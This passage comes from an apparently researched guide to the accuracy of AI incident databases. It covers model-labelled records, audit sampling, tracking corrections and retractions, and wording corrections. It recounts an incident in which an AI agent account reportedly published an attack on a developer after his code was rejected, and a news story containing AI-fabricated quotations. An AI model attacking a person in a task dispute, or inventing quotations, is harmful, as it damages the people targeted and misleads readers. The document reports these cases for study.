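| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: both right | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model did well on the combined judgement but was much worse than people at recognising the relevant event in the car cases. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check because it had few raters and ran one model only once. One person agreed perfectly with the model on the combined judgement about chatbots, and the researchers suspect this person may have seen the model's answers.

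In a much larger check from software security, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models vote on which of 20 security risks each of 6,639 records belonged to. They measured *precision*, the share of records given a label that actually fit it. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, but 13% for weaknesses in the way systems store text as numbers. It was 31% for exposure of a system's hidden instructions, partly because attackers often expose those instructions in order to inject their own, so many records fit both categories. These rates don't apply to AIID or AIM, because nearly all the records were software-vulnerability notices and only 342 came from a database of AI harms. They do show that an average accuracy figure can hide categories in which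 most labels are wrong.

Researchers who know a classifier's error rates can correct its totals. If the classifier labels 100 records as fraud with a precision of 60%, about 60 of them are fraud. If it also finds only 75% of all fraud cases (its *recall*), the true total is about 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate version that also accounts for the uncertainty in both rates. The correction can't identify which of the 100 records are the 40 or so with the wrong label.

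### How far human checkers agree

All these tests treat human judgement as the standard, but people often disagree about incidents. Agreement between MIT's two reviewers was only 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on the EU risk levels, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Since agreement on severity was so low, some of the 20% of ratings that Mylius found to differ from one person's might have matched another's.

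Paeth and colleagues report that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced disagreement among the people who classified harms for AIID but did not remove it, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed. Harms such as damage to democratic debate are especially hard to classify because nobody can be sure they occurred.

High agreement among people doesn't prove that a model is accurate. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to identify how organisations responded to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository. Three people labelled a sample of 200, with a reliability of 93% for the type of response and 90% for who was responsible. Those percentages measure how consistently the three people labelled the sample, not how often the model was wrong.

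People who see a model's answer first may go along with it. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers looked at a model's classifications of 100 incidents and marked whether they agreed. Lambros and Wilson used a stricter method on 1,200 records. A reviewer labelled each record from its text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The first label differed from the models' joint answer for 75% of records and the final decision for 46% (553 records), so the reviewer switched to the models' answer about 350 times. Some of those changes probably fixed mistakes and others may have been deference, but with only one reviewer there is no way to tell which.

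### Safeguards for generated records

The most useful safeguard is to store a passage from the source with every field a model fills in. For example, the database would store an incident date of 2 March along with the sentence that gives the date. A program can confirm that the sentence is in the article, and a person can judge in a few seconds whether it supports the date. AIM's reasons are less useful for this because they paraphrase the article.

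Models also need a way to answer "unknown", although this doesn't prevent every error. About 38% of the 1,200 hand-checked records in Lambros and Wilson's test fitted none of the categories, and the main classifier mislabelled all of these because it never answered "out of scope". A stronger model that could give this answer correctly identified about half of them.

Databases should record "unknown" separately from technical failures. Mengesha and colleagues instruct their model to return "indeterminate" in doubtful cases, but their program also records "indeterminate" if three attempts to reach the model fail. A record with unclear text then looks the same as one the model never processed.

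Human review is practical if it covers only the fields where an error could hurt someone or change a count: the date, the named people and companies, the AI system, and the type and severity of harm. At five minutes per entry, reviewing the 10 to 30 entries that AIM adds each day would take between 50 minutes and two and a half hours. If that is too much, the database can run the model several times and send a person only the entries on which its answers differ, though this misses any error the model makes every time. In MIT's test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification in 94% of repeated runs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 69%.

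Labels on generated text are the weakest of these measures, because they warn readers without correcting errors. They also need to cover all the generated text. In AIM's June 2026 entry, "[AI generated]" follows the summary and the reason for the overall classification, but not the title, the tags or the reasons under individual articles. A user who copies only the title and tags into a spreadsheet would lose the warning.

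### How to audit a database

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, recommend regular audits of incident databases for misreporting and misclassification. They also show that an audit must start by defining an AI incident, since three of the six AIAAIC entries they examined might not count as one under some definitions.

Auditors should first write down what counts as a *material error*, meaning a mistake that could change how someone counts or uses a record. A reasonable list for incident records would include:

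- a date in the wrong month or year;
- a wrongly named person, company or AI system;
- a harm that the sources don't support, or a serious harm that the record omits;
- an allegation stated as fact;
- a quotation that doesn't match its source;
- a second entry for an event already in the database.

A misspelled word wouldn't count as an error unless it changed a name. Auditors should settle these rules before they open any records, because they may be tempted to excuse a common mistake after seeing it twenty times. For each error, they should note whether the record differs from its source reports or repeats a mistake in one of them. The database's maintainers can fix the first kind by changing how they write records, but the second requires better checking of reports.

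Next, a computer draws records at random from the complete list. Checking only the newest, most popular or most disputed records would give an error rate for those records alone. The complete list is easy to get from AIID because anyone can download a full snapshot. AIM limits downloads to 100 results at a time, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so an auditor would need at least 196 downloads to build the list.

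Two people then check every sampled record against primary sources. They should work separately and record their judgements before seeing each other's answers or the model's stored reasons. A third person can settle disagreements.

Suppose they check 200 records. One person flags 10 records as faulty and the other flags 9, with 7 in common, and the third person confirms that all 12 flagged records are faulty. The two checkers agree on 195 of the 200 records, or 97.5%. Their kappa is only about 0.72, because most records are sound and two careless checkers would also agree most of the time.

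The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty records both people missed. The second checker found 7 of the first checker's 10 faulty records, which suggests that the second checker finds about 70% of all faulty records. If the 9 records on the second checker's list are 70% of the total, there are about 13 faulty records. The two lists together contain 12, so both people probably missed one. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

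The measured error rate is 12 ÷ 200 = 6%. Another random sample would give a somewhat different number, so the auditors should also report a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The Wilson method, which works well for small percentages, gives an interval of roughly 3.5% to 10%. If the sample had come from AIM's 19,533 entries, that interval would correspond to about 700 to 2,000 faulty entries. The auditors would need four times as many records to halve the interval's width. For example, 48 faulty records out of 800 would give an interval of 4.6% to 7.9%. The size of the database makes little difference, so a sample of 200 is about as informative for AIM as for the much smaller AIID.

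Auditors will be unable to check some records because the primary source is missing or private. They should report these records separately and not assume that they are correct. If 20 of the 200 records could not be checked and 12 of the others were faulty, the sample's error rate would be between 6%, if all 20 were correct, and 16%, if all 20 were faulty.

Two people who each check all 200 records would need 100 to 260 hours in total, based on the earlier rough estimate of 15 to 39 minutes for a full check. A small team could spread this over a year by checking four records a week.

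An audit like this could also measure how often incident records contain fabricated details. None of the validation studies described here did so for AIID, AIM or the tools built on them. They mostly tested whether a model chose the right category, and a model can do that while getting a name or number wrong. MIT acknowledges that models occasionally invent details when they read incident reports, but gives no rate.

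Fabricated details may be so rare that a small audit finds none even though the database contains some. When a random sample of *n* records contains no errors of a given kind, the upper end of the 95% range for the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. If an audit of 200 records found no fabricated details, the rate could therefore still be as high as 1.5%, or about 290 entries in AIM.

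## Finding out that a source has been corrected or withdrawn

An incident record that was accurate when published can be out of date a week later if an outlet changes a story that the record cites. A *correction* is a public change to a published text that states what was wrong. A *retraction* is a publisher's public withdrawal of a whole article or paper. Outlets have no list of the databases that used their stories, so database editors have to check for corrections and retractions themselves.

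Most of what researchers know about what happens after a source is withdrawn comes from studying scientific papers, which are easier to study because journals usually publish a notice when they retract one. None of the citation figures below were measured on news articles or incident records.

### How often authors cite retracted papers

In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of the 7,813 papers that PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, listed as retracted in August 2020. They found 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction. The citing article mentioned the retraction in only 722 of these cases (5.4%).

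To find these mentions, the researchers searched for word stems such as "retract" and "withdr" in the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side. They also looked for articles that cited the retraction notice itself. They read every match and removed 100 false ones, such as those where "withdrawal" referred to a drug symptom. The search would have missed wording such as "later discredited", so the true share may be slightly higher. However, if an article mentioned a paper's retraction once, every sentence in the article that cited that paper counted. Counting each pair of citing article and retracted paper only once gives a share of 422 of 9,405, or 4.5%.

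Most retracted papers are rarely cited afterwards. Half of those in the study had two or fewer later citations, and three-quarters had six or fewer, but one had 844.

Schneider and other colleagues had already studied a single fraudulent clinical trial in more depth, in work published in 2020. As Hsiao and Schneider summarise it, only 5 of 112 later citations mentioned the retraction. The team also took 35 papers that had described the trial's methods or results and found 161 papers that cited them. Of those 161, 23 relied on information from the trial without citing it, so anyone checking their reference lists for retracted work would have missed the trial.

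Newer studies of other fields also found that retracted papers continue to be cited. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (2023) found that 76 of 120 retracted papers still gained citations at least a year after their retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024) covers research on small molecules that may help doctors detect disease. Of the 792 retracted articles that had been cited, 621 (78%) were cited at least once after retraction, and 238 were cited more often after retraction than before.

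The microRNA study concludes that retraction was not associated with fewer citations, but its evidence is weak. A paper retracted one year after publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand and may have many years to collect them afterwards. The study also tracked the running total of later citations, which can't fall. Hsiao and Schneider describe a fairer comparison, using equal periods, in which citations dropped for 240 of 250 retracted articles. Some of that drop would have happened anyway as the articles aged. Retraction probably does reduce citations, but authors who still cite a retracted paper seldom tell their readers that it was retracted.

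Authors who cite a retracted paper are much more likely to mention the retraction if it is famous. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, examined 1,153 works that cited the 1998 paper claiming a link between a childhood vaccine and autism. The table gives their result for the years after the full retraction in 2010, along with other results that Hsiao and Schneider collected. The studies counted citations in slightly different ways.

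| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share that mentioned the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| One fraudulent clinical trial | 112 | 4.5% |
| Biomedical papers in PubMed | 13,252 | 5.4% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| The vaccine and autism paper, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

Even for perhaps the best-known retraction in medicine, 142 of the 502 works citing the paper didn't mention that it had been retracted. Few withdrawn news stories get nearly as much publicity.

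### Why the citations continue

Some authors finish writing before the paper they cite is retracted. Hsiao and Schneider tried to allow for this by leaving out citations from the year of the retraction, but their count could still include a January citation of a paper retracted the month before. They cite a median delay of 224 days between submission and publication at medical journals, with a maximum of 1,034. Delays like these can explain citations in the first year or two after a retraction, but not those that several studies have found more than ten years later.

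Other authors may have good reasons to cite a retracted paper, such as discussing scientific fraud or explaining why they left the paper out of a review. But they nearly always have to mention the retraction, so their citations fall within the 5.4% and can't explain the rest. Even within that group, Hsiao and Schneider classified 453 of the 722 citing sentences as ordinary references to related work, 62 as examples of problematic science and 35 as explanations for excluding a paper. Hsiao did most of the sorting, and a second person who sorted a sample of 100 agreed only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.63.

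Missing labels are a more plausible cause. One study in their review looked up 150 retracted papers on publishers' websites and in six databases. Publishers had labelled 88% of the PDFs and linked 74% of the papers to a retraction notice. PubMed had a label on every paper, while CINAHL, an index used mainly in nursing, had none. In computer science, about 82% of the official versions of retracted papers had a clear label, but copies in university archives and elsewhere may not. A researcher who finds an unlabelled copy through Google Scholar could easily take it for a sound paper.

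Yet missing labels can't be the main explanation. Between 80% and 90% of official copies had a label, but only about one in twenty citing sentences came with a mention of the retraction. The figures come from different samples, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

That leaves authors who never look at the official copy again. They may have saved the PDF years earlier, or taken the reference from another paper without opening the original. This fits the finding that, both before and after a retraction, authors cited the paper mostly in introductions and discussions of results, often as background, which seldom requires rereading it. But Hsiao and Schneider studied finished articles, not how authors worked, and some authors may have known about the retraction and chosen not to mention it.

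An incident database can miss a correction, much like an author working from a saved PDF. The report texts that AIID stores don't change when an outlet corrects the original page.

### Registers, warnings and standards for papers

Science has three tools for this problem, the first of which is a register of retractions. The website Retraction Watch has for years collected retractions in a database, with the date and reason for each. In 2023 Crossref, the non-profit that registers permanent identifiers for scholarly papers, acquired the database and made it free to download. A program can now check a list of references against it in seconds.

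Reference managers, the programs that authors use to store and insert citations, can run this check automatically. Zotero, which is free, compares its users' libraries with the Retraction Watch data, marks any retracted paper, and warns users again if they try to cite it.

The third tool is a common standard. In 2024 the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO) published a recommended practice for communicating retractions. NISO asks publishers to put the word "RETRACTED" at the start of the paper's title, publish a separate notice that anyone can read, link the notice and the paper, and pass the same information to indexes. The practice doesn't cover when a journal should retract a paper. It is meant to prevent a paper from being labeled as retracted on one website but not on another.

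The studies above can't show whether these tools work. Hsiao and Schneider drew their citing sentences from articles collected in May 2019, before Crossref released the data and NISO made its recommendation. But labels alone may not help much, since biomedical authors, who use PubMed heavily, rarely mentioned retractions even though PubMed had labelled every paper in the sample.

A warning in a reference manager should work better in principle, because it appears while the author is writing, without the author having to look the paper up again. It won't help authors who type their references by hand, or those who repeat a finding from a later paper, as 23 papers did with the fraudulent trial. Suelzer and colleagues called for improvements to citation software and better marking by publishers and databases.

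An incident editor can use the Crossref data directly for any scientific paper attached to a record. That will cover only a small share of reports, because most are news articles.

### What news lacks

News has no common register of corrections and retractions, and most articles have no permanent identifier apart from a web address. The outlet can replace the text at that address, delete it, or leave it up with a note, so the people who maintain an incident database have to check the page itself to find out whether a report has been corrected or withdrawn.

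The Ars Technica story about Shambaugh went through several of these stages in three days. According to Ars Technica's *Retraction* (2026), the site published the story at 2:40 pm Eastern time on Friday 13 February and removed it at 4:22 pm. Readers at first found only an error page, and the editor's note followed on Sunday after 1 pm, according to 404 Media.

Neither notice is complete. The editor's note, as AIID stores it, says that the article contained fabricated quotations and names Shambaugh, but doesn't give the article's headline. The separate retraction notice gives the headline, but the only reason it gives is that the story "did not meet our standards". Someone who searched for the headline could find the second notice and still not know what was false. Neither notice lists the false quotations, so an editor who had copied a sentence from the story would need a saved copy of the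 story, or Shambaugh's own account, to check whether that sentence was one of them.

Outlets also revise stories for ordinary reasons. 404 Media's article about the affair ends with an undated line saying that the site added a statement from Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible. The metadata for Shambaugh's original blog post shows that it was published on 12 February and last changed on 20 February. At least some of the changes were harmless, since the post now links to three that he wrote later. But a modification date doesn't show which words changed, and a news site can alter a sentence without adding a note, so the only way to identify the changes is to compare the page with an earlier copy.

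### A procedure for monitoring reports

A database can do most of this work with simple software:

1. **Save.** When an editor attaches a report, the program saves the text, headline, byline, date and address, and records the time. It also asks a public web archive to store the page, so that outsiders can check the saved copy.
2. **Fetch again.** The program reopens the page after one day, three days, a week, a month, three months, six months and a year, and once a year after that.
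3. **Compare.** It removes menus and advertisements, then lists every sentence that the outlet has added, deleted or changed. Changes to quotations, names, numbers and dates go to the top of the list.
4. **Search for a notice.** It looks for words such as "correction", "editor's note", "clarification" and "retraction" on the page and on the outlet's corrections page, if there is one. Because a notice may have its own address, it also searches the web for the article's headline together with these words.
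5. **Flag.** It marks every incident record that has the report attached, and every other report that an editor has traced back to it.
6. **Review.** A person reads the change and decides whether it affects the record.

The schedule is a compromise. Ars Technica withdrew its story in under two hours, but the *New York Times* took 17 days to correct its false quotation from Pierre Poilievre. If an editor had attached the *Times* article on the day it appeared, the program would have found the correction at the one-month check, 13 days late. Weekly checks during the first month would cut that delay to four days. About 55% of the retractions in Hsiao and Schneider's data came within two years of publication, but one journal retracted a paper after 45 years. News outlets may behave differently from journals, but a yearly check takes so little work that there is no good reason to stop checking.

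Checking AIID's reports on this schedule would take about 415 page visits a week. The database added about 45 reports a week in the middle of 2026, and checking each one seven times in its first year comes to about 315 visits a week. Yearly checks of the 5,300 or so reports it already held in October 2025 add about 100. A program can make all these visits in minutes. If 5% of them turned up a change that needed a person's attention, and each change took two minutes to review, an editor would spend about 42 minutes a week on them. The 5% and the two minutes are guesses, and a badly tuned program that reported every new advertisement would take up far more of the editor's time.

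The program's result needs careful reading, because a missing page isn't necessarily a withdrawn one.

| What the program finds | Possible causes | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|
| An error page | A withdrawal, a new address or a technical fault | Tries again, searches for the headline and checks a web archive |
| A notice in place of the article | A retraction | Reviews every record that depends on the article |
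| Changed text with a note | A correction or an added statement | Compares the changed sentence with the facts in the record |
| Changed text without a note | A routine update or a silent correction | Does the same, and asks the newsroom if a fact has changed |
| A login page | A paywall | Opens the article by hand |

Until the editor knows why an article is missing, the accurate label is "unavailable since 13 February". Labelling it "retracted" would imply that the outlet had judged the article unsound, which could be unfair to the reporter if the only evidence is a broken link.

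The fifth step depends on work that editors did earlier. A program can find the records attached to a report only if the database lists them, and it can find the affected fields only if the database stored the passage behind each one. Earlier work also helps with copies. Suppose the local newspaper withdraws its story about the imaginary hospital whose AI cancelled forty appointments. Its eight syndicated copies and rewrites may stay online unchanged, and a program that checked only those pages would find no problem. An editor who has already grouped them under the newspaper's story can flag them all together.

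A language model could help with the third step by sorting changes into trivial and important ones. Letting it hide any would be unwise, because it might dismiss an important one-word change, such as "delayed" to "cancelled". Showing the old and new sentences side by side lets a person spot such a change in a few seconds.

### Tracing the Shambaugh story through AIID

The withdrawn Ars Technica story would have been an obvious source for a record of the original event, in which an account called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Shambaugh. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database covers that event but doesn't include the story. Its six reports are four posts from Shambaugh's blog, an article from the technology site The Register, and Ars Technica's short retraction notice.

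The notice's title begins with "Retraction:", and the stored text contains the publication and removal times but no part of the withdrawn story. The record's description contains none of the known false quotations. According to the description, Shambaugh "reported" the attack, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model. This is more careful than the withdrawn story's headline, which presented the agent's role as a fact. The editor also had better evidence in Shambaugh's own account and The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), which quotes what he really wrote.

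One false quotation remains in the record, in the full text of a report. In his second post, Shambaugh reproduces the passage about "a persistent public record" to deny writing it, and a line directly below attributes it to Ars Technica "misquoting me". A person reading the post will see at once that the quotation is false, but a program that collects quotations might treat it as genuine, because the passage includes the words "Shambaugh wrote" and appears on Shambaugh's own website. A program that cut the text into short pieces could easily separate the quotation from the line that identifies it as false.

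The post can also mislead anyone who checks the quotation with a short search. A few sentences later, Shambaugh complains that the false version has become "part of the persistent public record". He wrote those words only after Ars Technica had attributed similar ones to him. An editor who searched his blog for "persistent public record" would find a match and might conclude that the quotation was real. Searching for the full sentence and checking the date of the page avoids this mistake.

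One field in the record is harder to trace. AIID lists "supply-chain gatekeepers" among the parties that the agent allegedly harmed. Shambaugh used the term "supply chain gatekeeper" in a passage that *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) quoted the day before Ars Technica published its story, but one of the false quotations used the same term. Shambaugh's post is the likelier origin because it is attached to the record and the withdrawn story isn't. The tag is reasonable either way, but readers can't confirm its origin from the record, which doesn't link the tag to a sentence in a source.

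The retraction notice is probably also why the whole record has the label "Responded". It is the only one of the six reports that AIID tags as a "post-incident response", a category for what organisations do after an incident. But Ars Technica was responding to its own misquotation, not to the agent's attack. A researcher who used the label to count how often companies respond when their AI systems cause harm would count this case wrongly.

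AIID did well on the main question, but this was an easy case. The story was online for less than two hours, so an editor would have had to be very quick to attach it before it disappeared. A harder case is an article that has been in a record for weeks when the correction arrives, as would have happened with the *Times*.

### The separate records about the retraction

The AI Incident Database (AIID) treats the false quotations as a separate incident, *Incident 1392*, dated 13 February. The two records link to each other. Separating them is sensible because the events involve different AI systems and different people responsible, although Shambaugh is an alleged victim in both. The description of Incident 1392 doesn't repeat any of the false quotations, but one of its attached reports, the 404 Media article, prints one and states that it doesn't appear in Shambaugh's blog.

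The record has changed since AIID created it. Dated copies of the database's pages show it with two reports, then four, then five, as editors added articles about the reporter's dismissal and, later, Ars Technica's published AI policy. Anyone using an early copy would miss the dismissal. The editor's note in Incident 1373 that links the two records also gives the other record's title with the word "Reportedly", which isn't in the title on that record's own page.

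The OECD's AIM entry on the reporter's dismissal is dated 3 March 2026, 18 days after the story appeared, and repeats none of the false quotations. However, someone counting AIM's incidents by month would put this one in March, although the harm to Shambaugh happened in February.

AIM doesn't appear to have an entry for the agent's attack itself, though a search may have missed one with a different title. If AIM had created an entry from early coverage, a false quotation could have stayed in the summary, because the OECD generates the summary only once. The Sunday note would have been early enough to be added to the entry as an article, but perhaps too late to change the summary.

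### Copies that outlived the retraction

The withdrawn story is still available in at least two other places, one of which is a web archive. A page on the Longterm Wiki site preserves the archived copy's address, which includes a timestamp equivalent to 2:48 pm Eastern time on 13 February, about nine minutes after Ars Technica published the story. This copy is useful to an editor because it shows exactly what the outlet withdrew, and its address makes clear that it is a page saved at a particular moment.

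The other is a repost, Creative Collaboration's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* (2026), which has the original headline, the date 13 February and at least one of the false quotations. A reader who searches for the headline can land on this page and take it for a normal article, and a program that gathers news for a database could record it as one.

The repost also seems to contain an error that neither of Ars Technica's notices mentions. According to its text, Shambaugh published his longer account "on Wednesday", but the data on his blog dates it to 12 February, a Thursday. Page data can be wrong, though Willison linked to the post that same Thursday, which fits. The mistake is minor but would be easy to copy into a record's timeline, and an editor who removed only the false quotations would leave it in place. A retraction is therefore a reason to recheck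 every fact taken from the article, including those the outlet never questioned.

If an editor had attached the repost, checking that page again would not have revealed the retraction, because Ars Technica controls only its own site. When a report credits or plainly copies another outlet, the program should therefore also monitor the original article, even if no editor attached it to the record.

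## Correcting the record

Once an editor confirms that a source is false or that its publisher has withdrawn it, the incident record may need anything from a one-word edit to deletion. The editor can decide by listing the facts in the record and crossing out those that rest only on that source. If the event, the AI system's role and the harm all still have support from other sources, the record can stay.

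If a record repeated the newspaper's false claim that forty appointments were cancelled at the imaginary hospital, only the record's description would need editing. If the hospital later discovered that a clerk had moved the appointments by hand, the record wouldn't belong in an AI incident database, because no AI system would have been involved.

### Types of correction

| Correction | When it fits | Main drawback |
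|---|---|---|
| Edit a field | A better source settles a date, name or number | Readers see no sign of the change |
| Add a note | A change needs explaining, or a dispute remains open | Hurried readers and programs may skip it |
| Mark a source as withdrawn | The publisher has retracted the article | Facts taken from it stay in the record until someone checks them |
| Replace the baseline report | Another source supports the event | The description may still follow the old source |
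| Split or merge records | One record covers two events, or two records cover one | Totals change, and old links break unless they redirect |
| Reclassify | The event is real but doesn't meet the definition of an incident | Earlier counts no longer match |
| Remove | No evidence supports the event or the AI system's role | People who follow an old link can't find out what happened |

Most serious errors need several of these corrections. If an outlet withdraws a baseline report, for example, the editor marks it, chooses a new one, and rewrites any claims that relied on the old one.

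Editors can easily forget to label a retracted article. The report fields that Atherton and McGregor list for AIID include title, author and date, but none for whether the publisher has retracted the article. Editors can attach a retraction notice as a separate report, as they did for the Ars Technica story. But if the retracted article is also in the record, its stored text has to stay as published, so it needs its own label. Otherwise MIT's classifier, which takes the reports as input, would still use the false version after an editor had corrected the description.

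Some claims should be marked as less certain rather than deleted. Paeth and colleagues note that editors can downgrade a "known" fact to "potential", so a cause that turns out to be unproven can stay in the record.

### AIID's rules on updates and reversals

Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors update a description only when new information changes the essential event, the harm or the way AI was involved. They revise tags when they learn who built a system or whom it harmed. They must also "correct errors transparently" and must not silently change which events an incident record covers.

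When later reporting undermines a record's main premise, for example by exposing a forged forensic report, editors pause work on the entry or revise it to show the uncertainty. They must not keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, they may need to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

These are good rules, but they don't specify where a transparent correction should appear. The editor's note is the obvious place, but Atherton and McGregor call notes about later developments "always optional" and ask editors to use the field sparingly. The description has little room for corrections, because it should be about 500 characters long and not become a "rolling news digest". An editor who replaced a false quotation without comment would ignore the general call for transparency without breaking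 any specific instruction to write a note.

The reason for this brevity is that most readers want to know what happened to the people involved, not how the entry developed, and a note for every misspelling would bury the important ones. AIID could settle the conflict by requiring dated notes only for material errors and briefly pointing to them in the description. Incident pages already have a "View History" link, but readers won't check it unless they suspect a change.

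Removal also needs a clearer rule. When AIID merges two records, the retired number redirects to the surviving one. The guide describes no equivalent for a record that editors remove because its premise was false. The OECD's account of AIM's methods, as of September 2025, describes no procedure for correcting an entry.

### Disputed and rejected software vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is the register closest to an incident database. It gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own number. Hundreds of organisations, mostly software companies and security groups, assign the numbers and write the entries. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, separate two situations that AIID's rules treat together.

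The organisation responsible for an entry can tag it "disputed" if people disagree about it. The organisation must explain the dispute in the entry, and CVE members that display the entry must show the tag and the explanation. The organisation can also reject an entry, with an explanation, if it decides that no vulnerability exists or that two numbers cover the same vulnerability. The rejected number stays visible. If the entry was a duplicate, it points to the number that was kept, according to *Decentralized Vulnerability Disclosure via Permissioned Blockchain* (2025).

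ThreatDown describes CVE-2020-19909, a disputed entry about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to the entry, a very large retry delay caused a numerical error. One of curl's developers replied that this was not a security vulnerability. The "disputed" tag lets users see the objection and decide for themselves whether to act.

In a CVE Program (2017) mailing-list discussion, one participant proposed recording the date, the objector's name and a reason, such as "crash only, no evidence of security impact", for each disputed entry. People who wanted to treat disputed entries differently could do so, and everyone else could keep using the list as usual. The CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags* allows the "disputed" tag to be temporary or indefinite, so an editor doesn't have to reach a conclusion that the evidence can't support.

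CVE preserves old text less well. When an organisation rejects a published entry, the system removes the entry's original data, according to ManKier's *cve-reject*, a manual page for software that manages the list. The organisation must replace this data with a rejection record, and it can publish the entry again later. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE board member Tod Beardsley complains that entries have no easy and obvious history of changes, so he had to reconstruct it from a public archive of the list's files.

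Beardsley counted about 110,000 entries numbered for 2023 to 2025. In January 2026, 351 of these carried the disputed tag and organisations had rejected another 117 after a dispute, together about 0.4% of the total. He concludes that most disputed entries survive. This fits the 2025 entries, where organisations rejected 18 of 138 disputed ones (13%), but for 2024 they rejected 82 of 187 (44%). The counts don't show whether the tag helps anyone who sees it make a better decision.

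An incident database could easily copy the disputed tag. If one laboratory considers a video a deepfake and another considers it genuine, the database could mark the record "AI involvement disputed", followed by a name, a date and a reason.

### Amended accident reports and replaced medical papers

Aviation authorities reopen investigations when important new evidence appears. In the United States, people with a direct interest in an accident can ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to reconsider its findings if they have new evidence or can show the findings are wrong.

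In February 1989 a cargo door tore off United Airlines Flight 811 near Honolulu, and nine passengers died. In its first report, in 1990, the NTSB concluded that the door had been improperly latched. Searchers then recovered the door from the Pacific floor. In 1992 the NTSB replaced that report with a second full one, attributing the accident to a faulty switch or wiring that had let the latches move after the door was closed.

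Both reports are still available, and the second identifies the one it replaces, so a reader can follow how the evidence changed the conclusion. The case shows that the procedure can correct a wrong cause, but not how many wrong causes remain because nobody petitioned or no new evidence turned up. Even without the means to search for physical evidence, an incident database can publish a complete new version of a report instead of a list of amendments that readers have to piece together.

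Some medical journals use "retraction with replacement" for honest errors that change a paper's results but leave the underlying work sound. Heckers, Bauchner and Flanagin described the practice in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2015. The journal withdraws the faulty paper and publishes a corrected one with an explanation. In the *JAMA* journals, readers can also open the old version with its errors marked.

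The best-known case is a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2013. Its researchers later found that some participants had not been assigned to diets at random. In 2018 they withdrew the paper and published a new analysis, which reported a similar benefit in more cautious language. Retracting the paper without replacing it would have discarded useful data, and a short correction would have understated the problem.

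It is hard to test whether replacement improves later citations. If the new paper keeps the old one's identifier, a citation doesn't show which version the citing author read.

### Why a correction may not undo an error

People who read a correction may still go on using the false information, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. Johnson and Seifert demonstrated it in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994) with a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read a series of short messages, one of which reported that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet near the fire. A later correction stated that the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as why there was so much smoke, many participants still referred to the paint and gas, although most could recall the correction.

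One explanation is that the correction removed the paint and gas without giving readers another cause for the fire, so they kept using the false one. When Johnson and Seifert supplied evidence of arson instead, readers relied on the false cause much less. In *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang found that a specific warning about the effect also helped. Combining the warning with an alternative explanation worked better than either alone, but the misinformation still had some influence.

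Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that corrections work but usually leave some of the misinformation's effect behind. Their estimates of the remaining effect differ widely. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled 52 results from 6,878 participants and estimated it at between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, which is large. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations. The two teams selected different studies, so an editor can rely on the direction of the effect but not its size.

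Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction came late. All three are common with incident records. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the original error, which is a good reason for a database to correct its own page and not just link to someone else's retraction.

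Fear that a correction will backfire and strengthen a false belief is a poor reason to leave an error uncorrected. Much of this worry goes back to *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which Nyhan and Reifler found that American conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that reliably backfired, though rare exceptions remain possible.

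Repeating the false claim in a correction seems safe. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) found that retractions worked better when they restated the misinformation than when they left it out, probably because readers could then connect the correction with what they remembered.

None of these experiments used incident records. Participants mostly read invented news stories or political claims and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas a policy researcher may return to a record months later with a decision to make.

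### How to word a correction

A correction should state what is true, what the record used to say, and why that was wrong. The true account should come first, though the order probably matters less than including it. Writing "The software delayed forty appointments; this record previously stated that it cancelled them" is more useful than writing "This record contained an inaccuracy" because it gives readers something to use in place of the error.

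Often the true cause is unknown. It is then better to describe what the evidence establishes and state exactly what remains unknown. An editor might be tempted to infer a likely cause from the warehouse experiment, but if that guess proved wrong, the database would have replaced one false cause with another.

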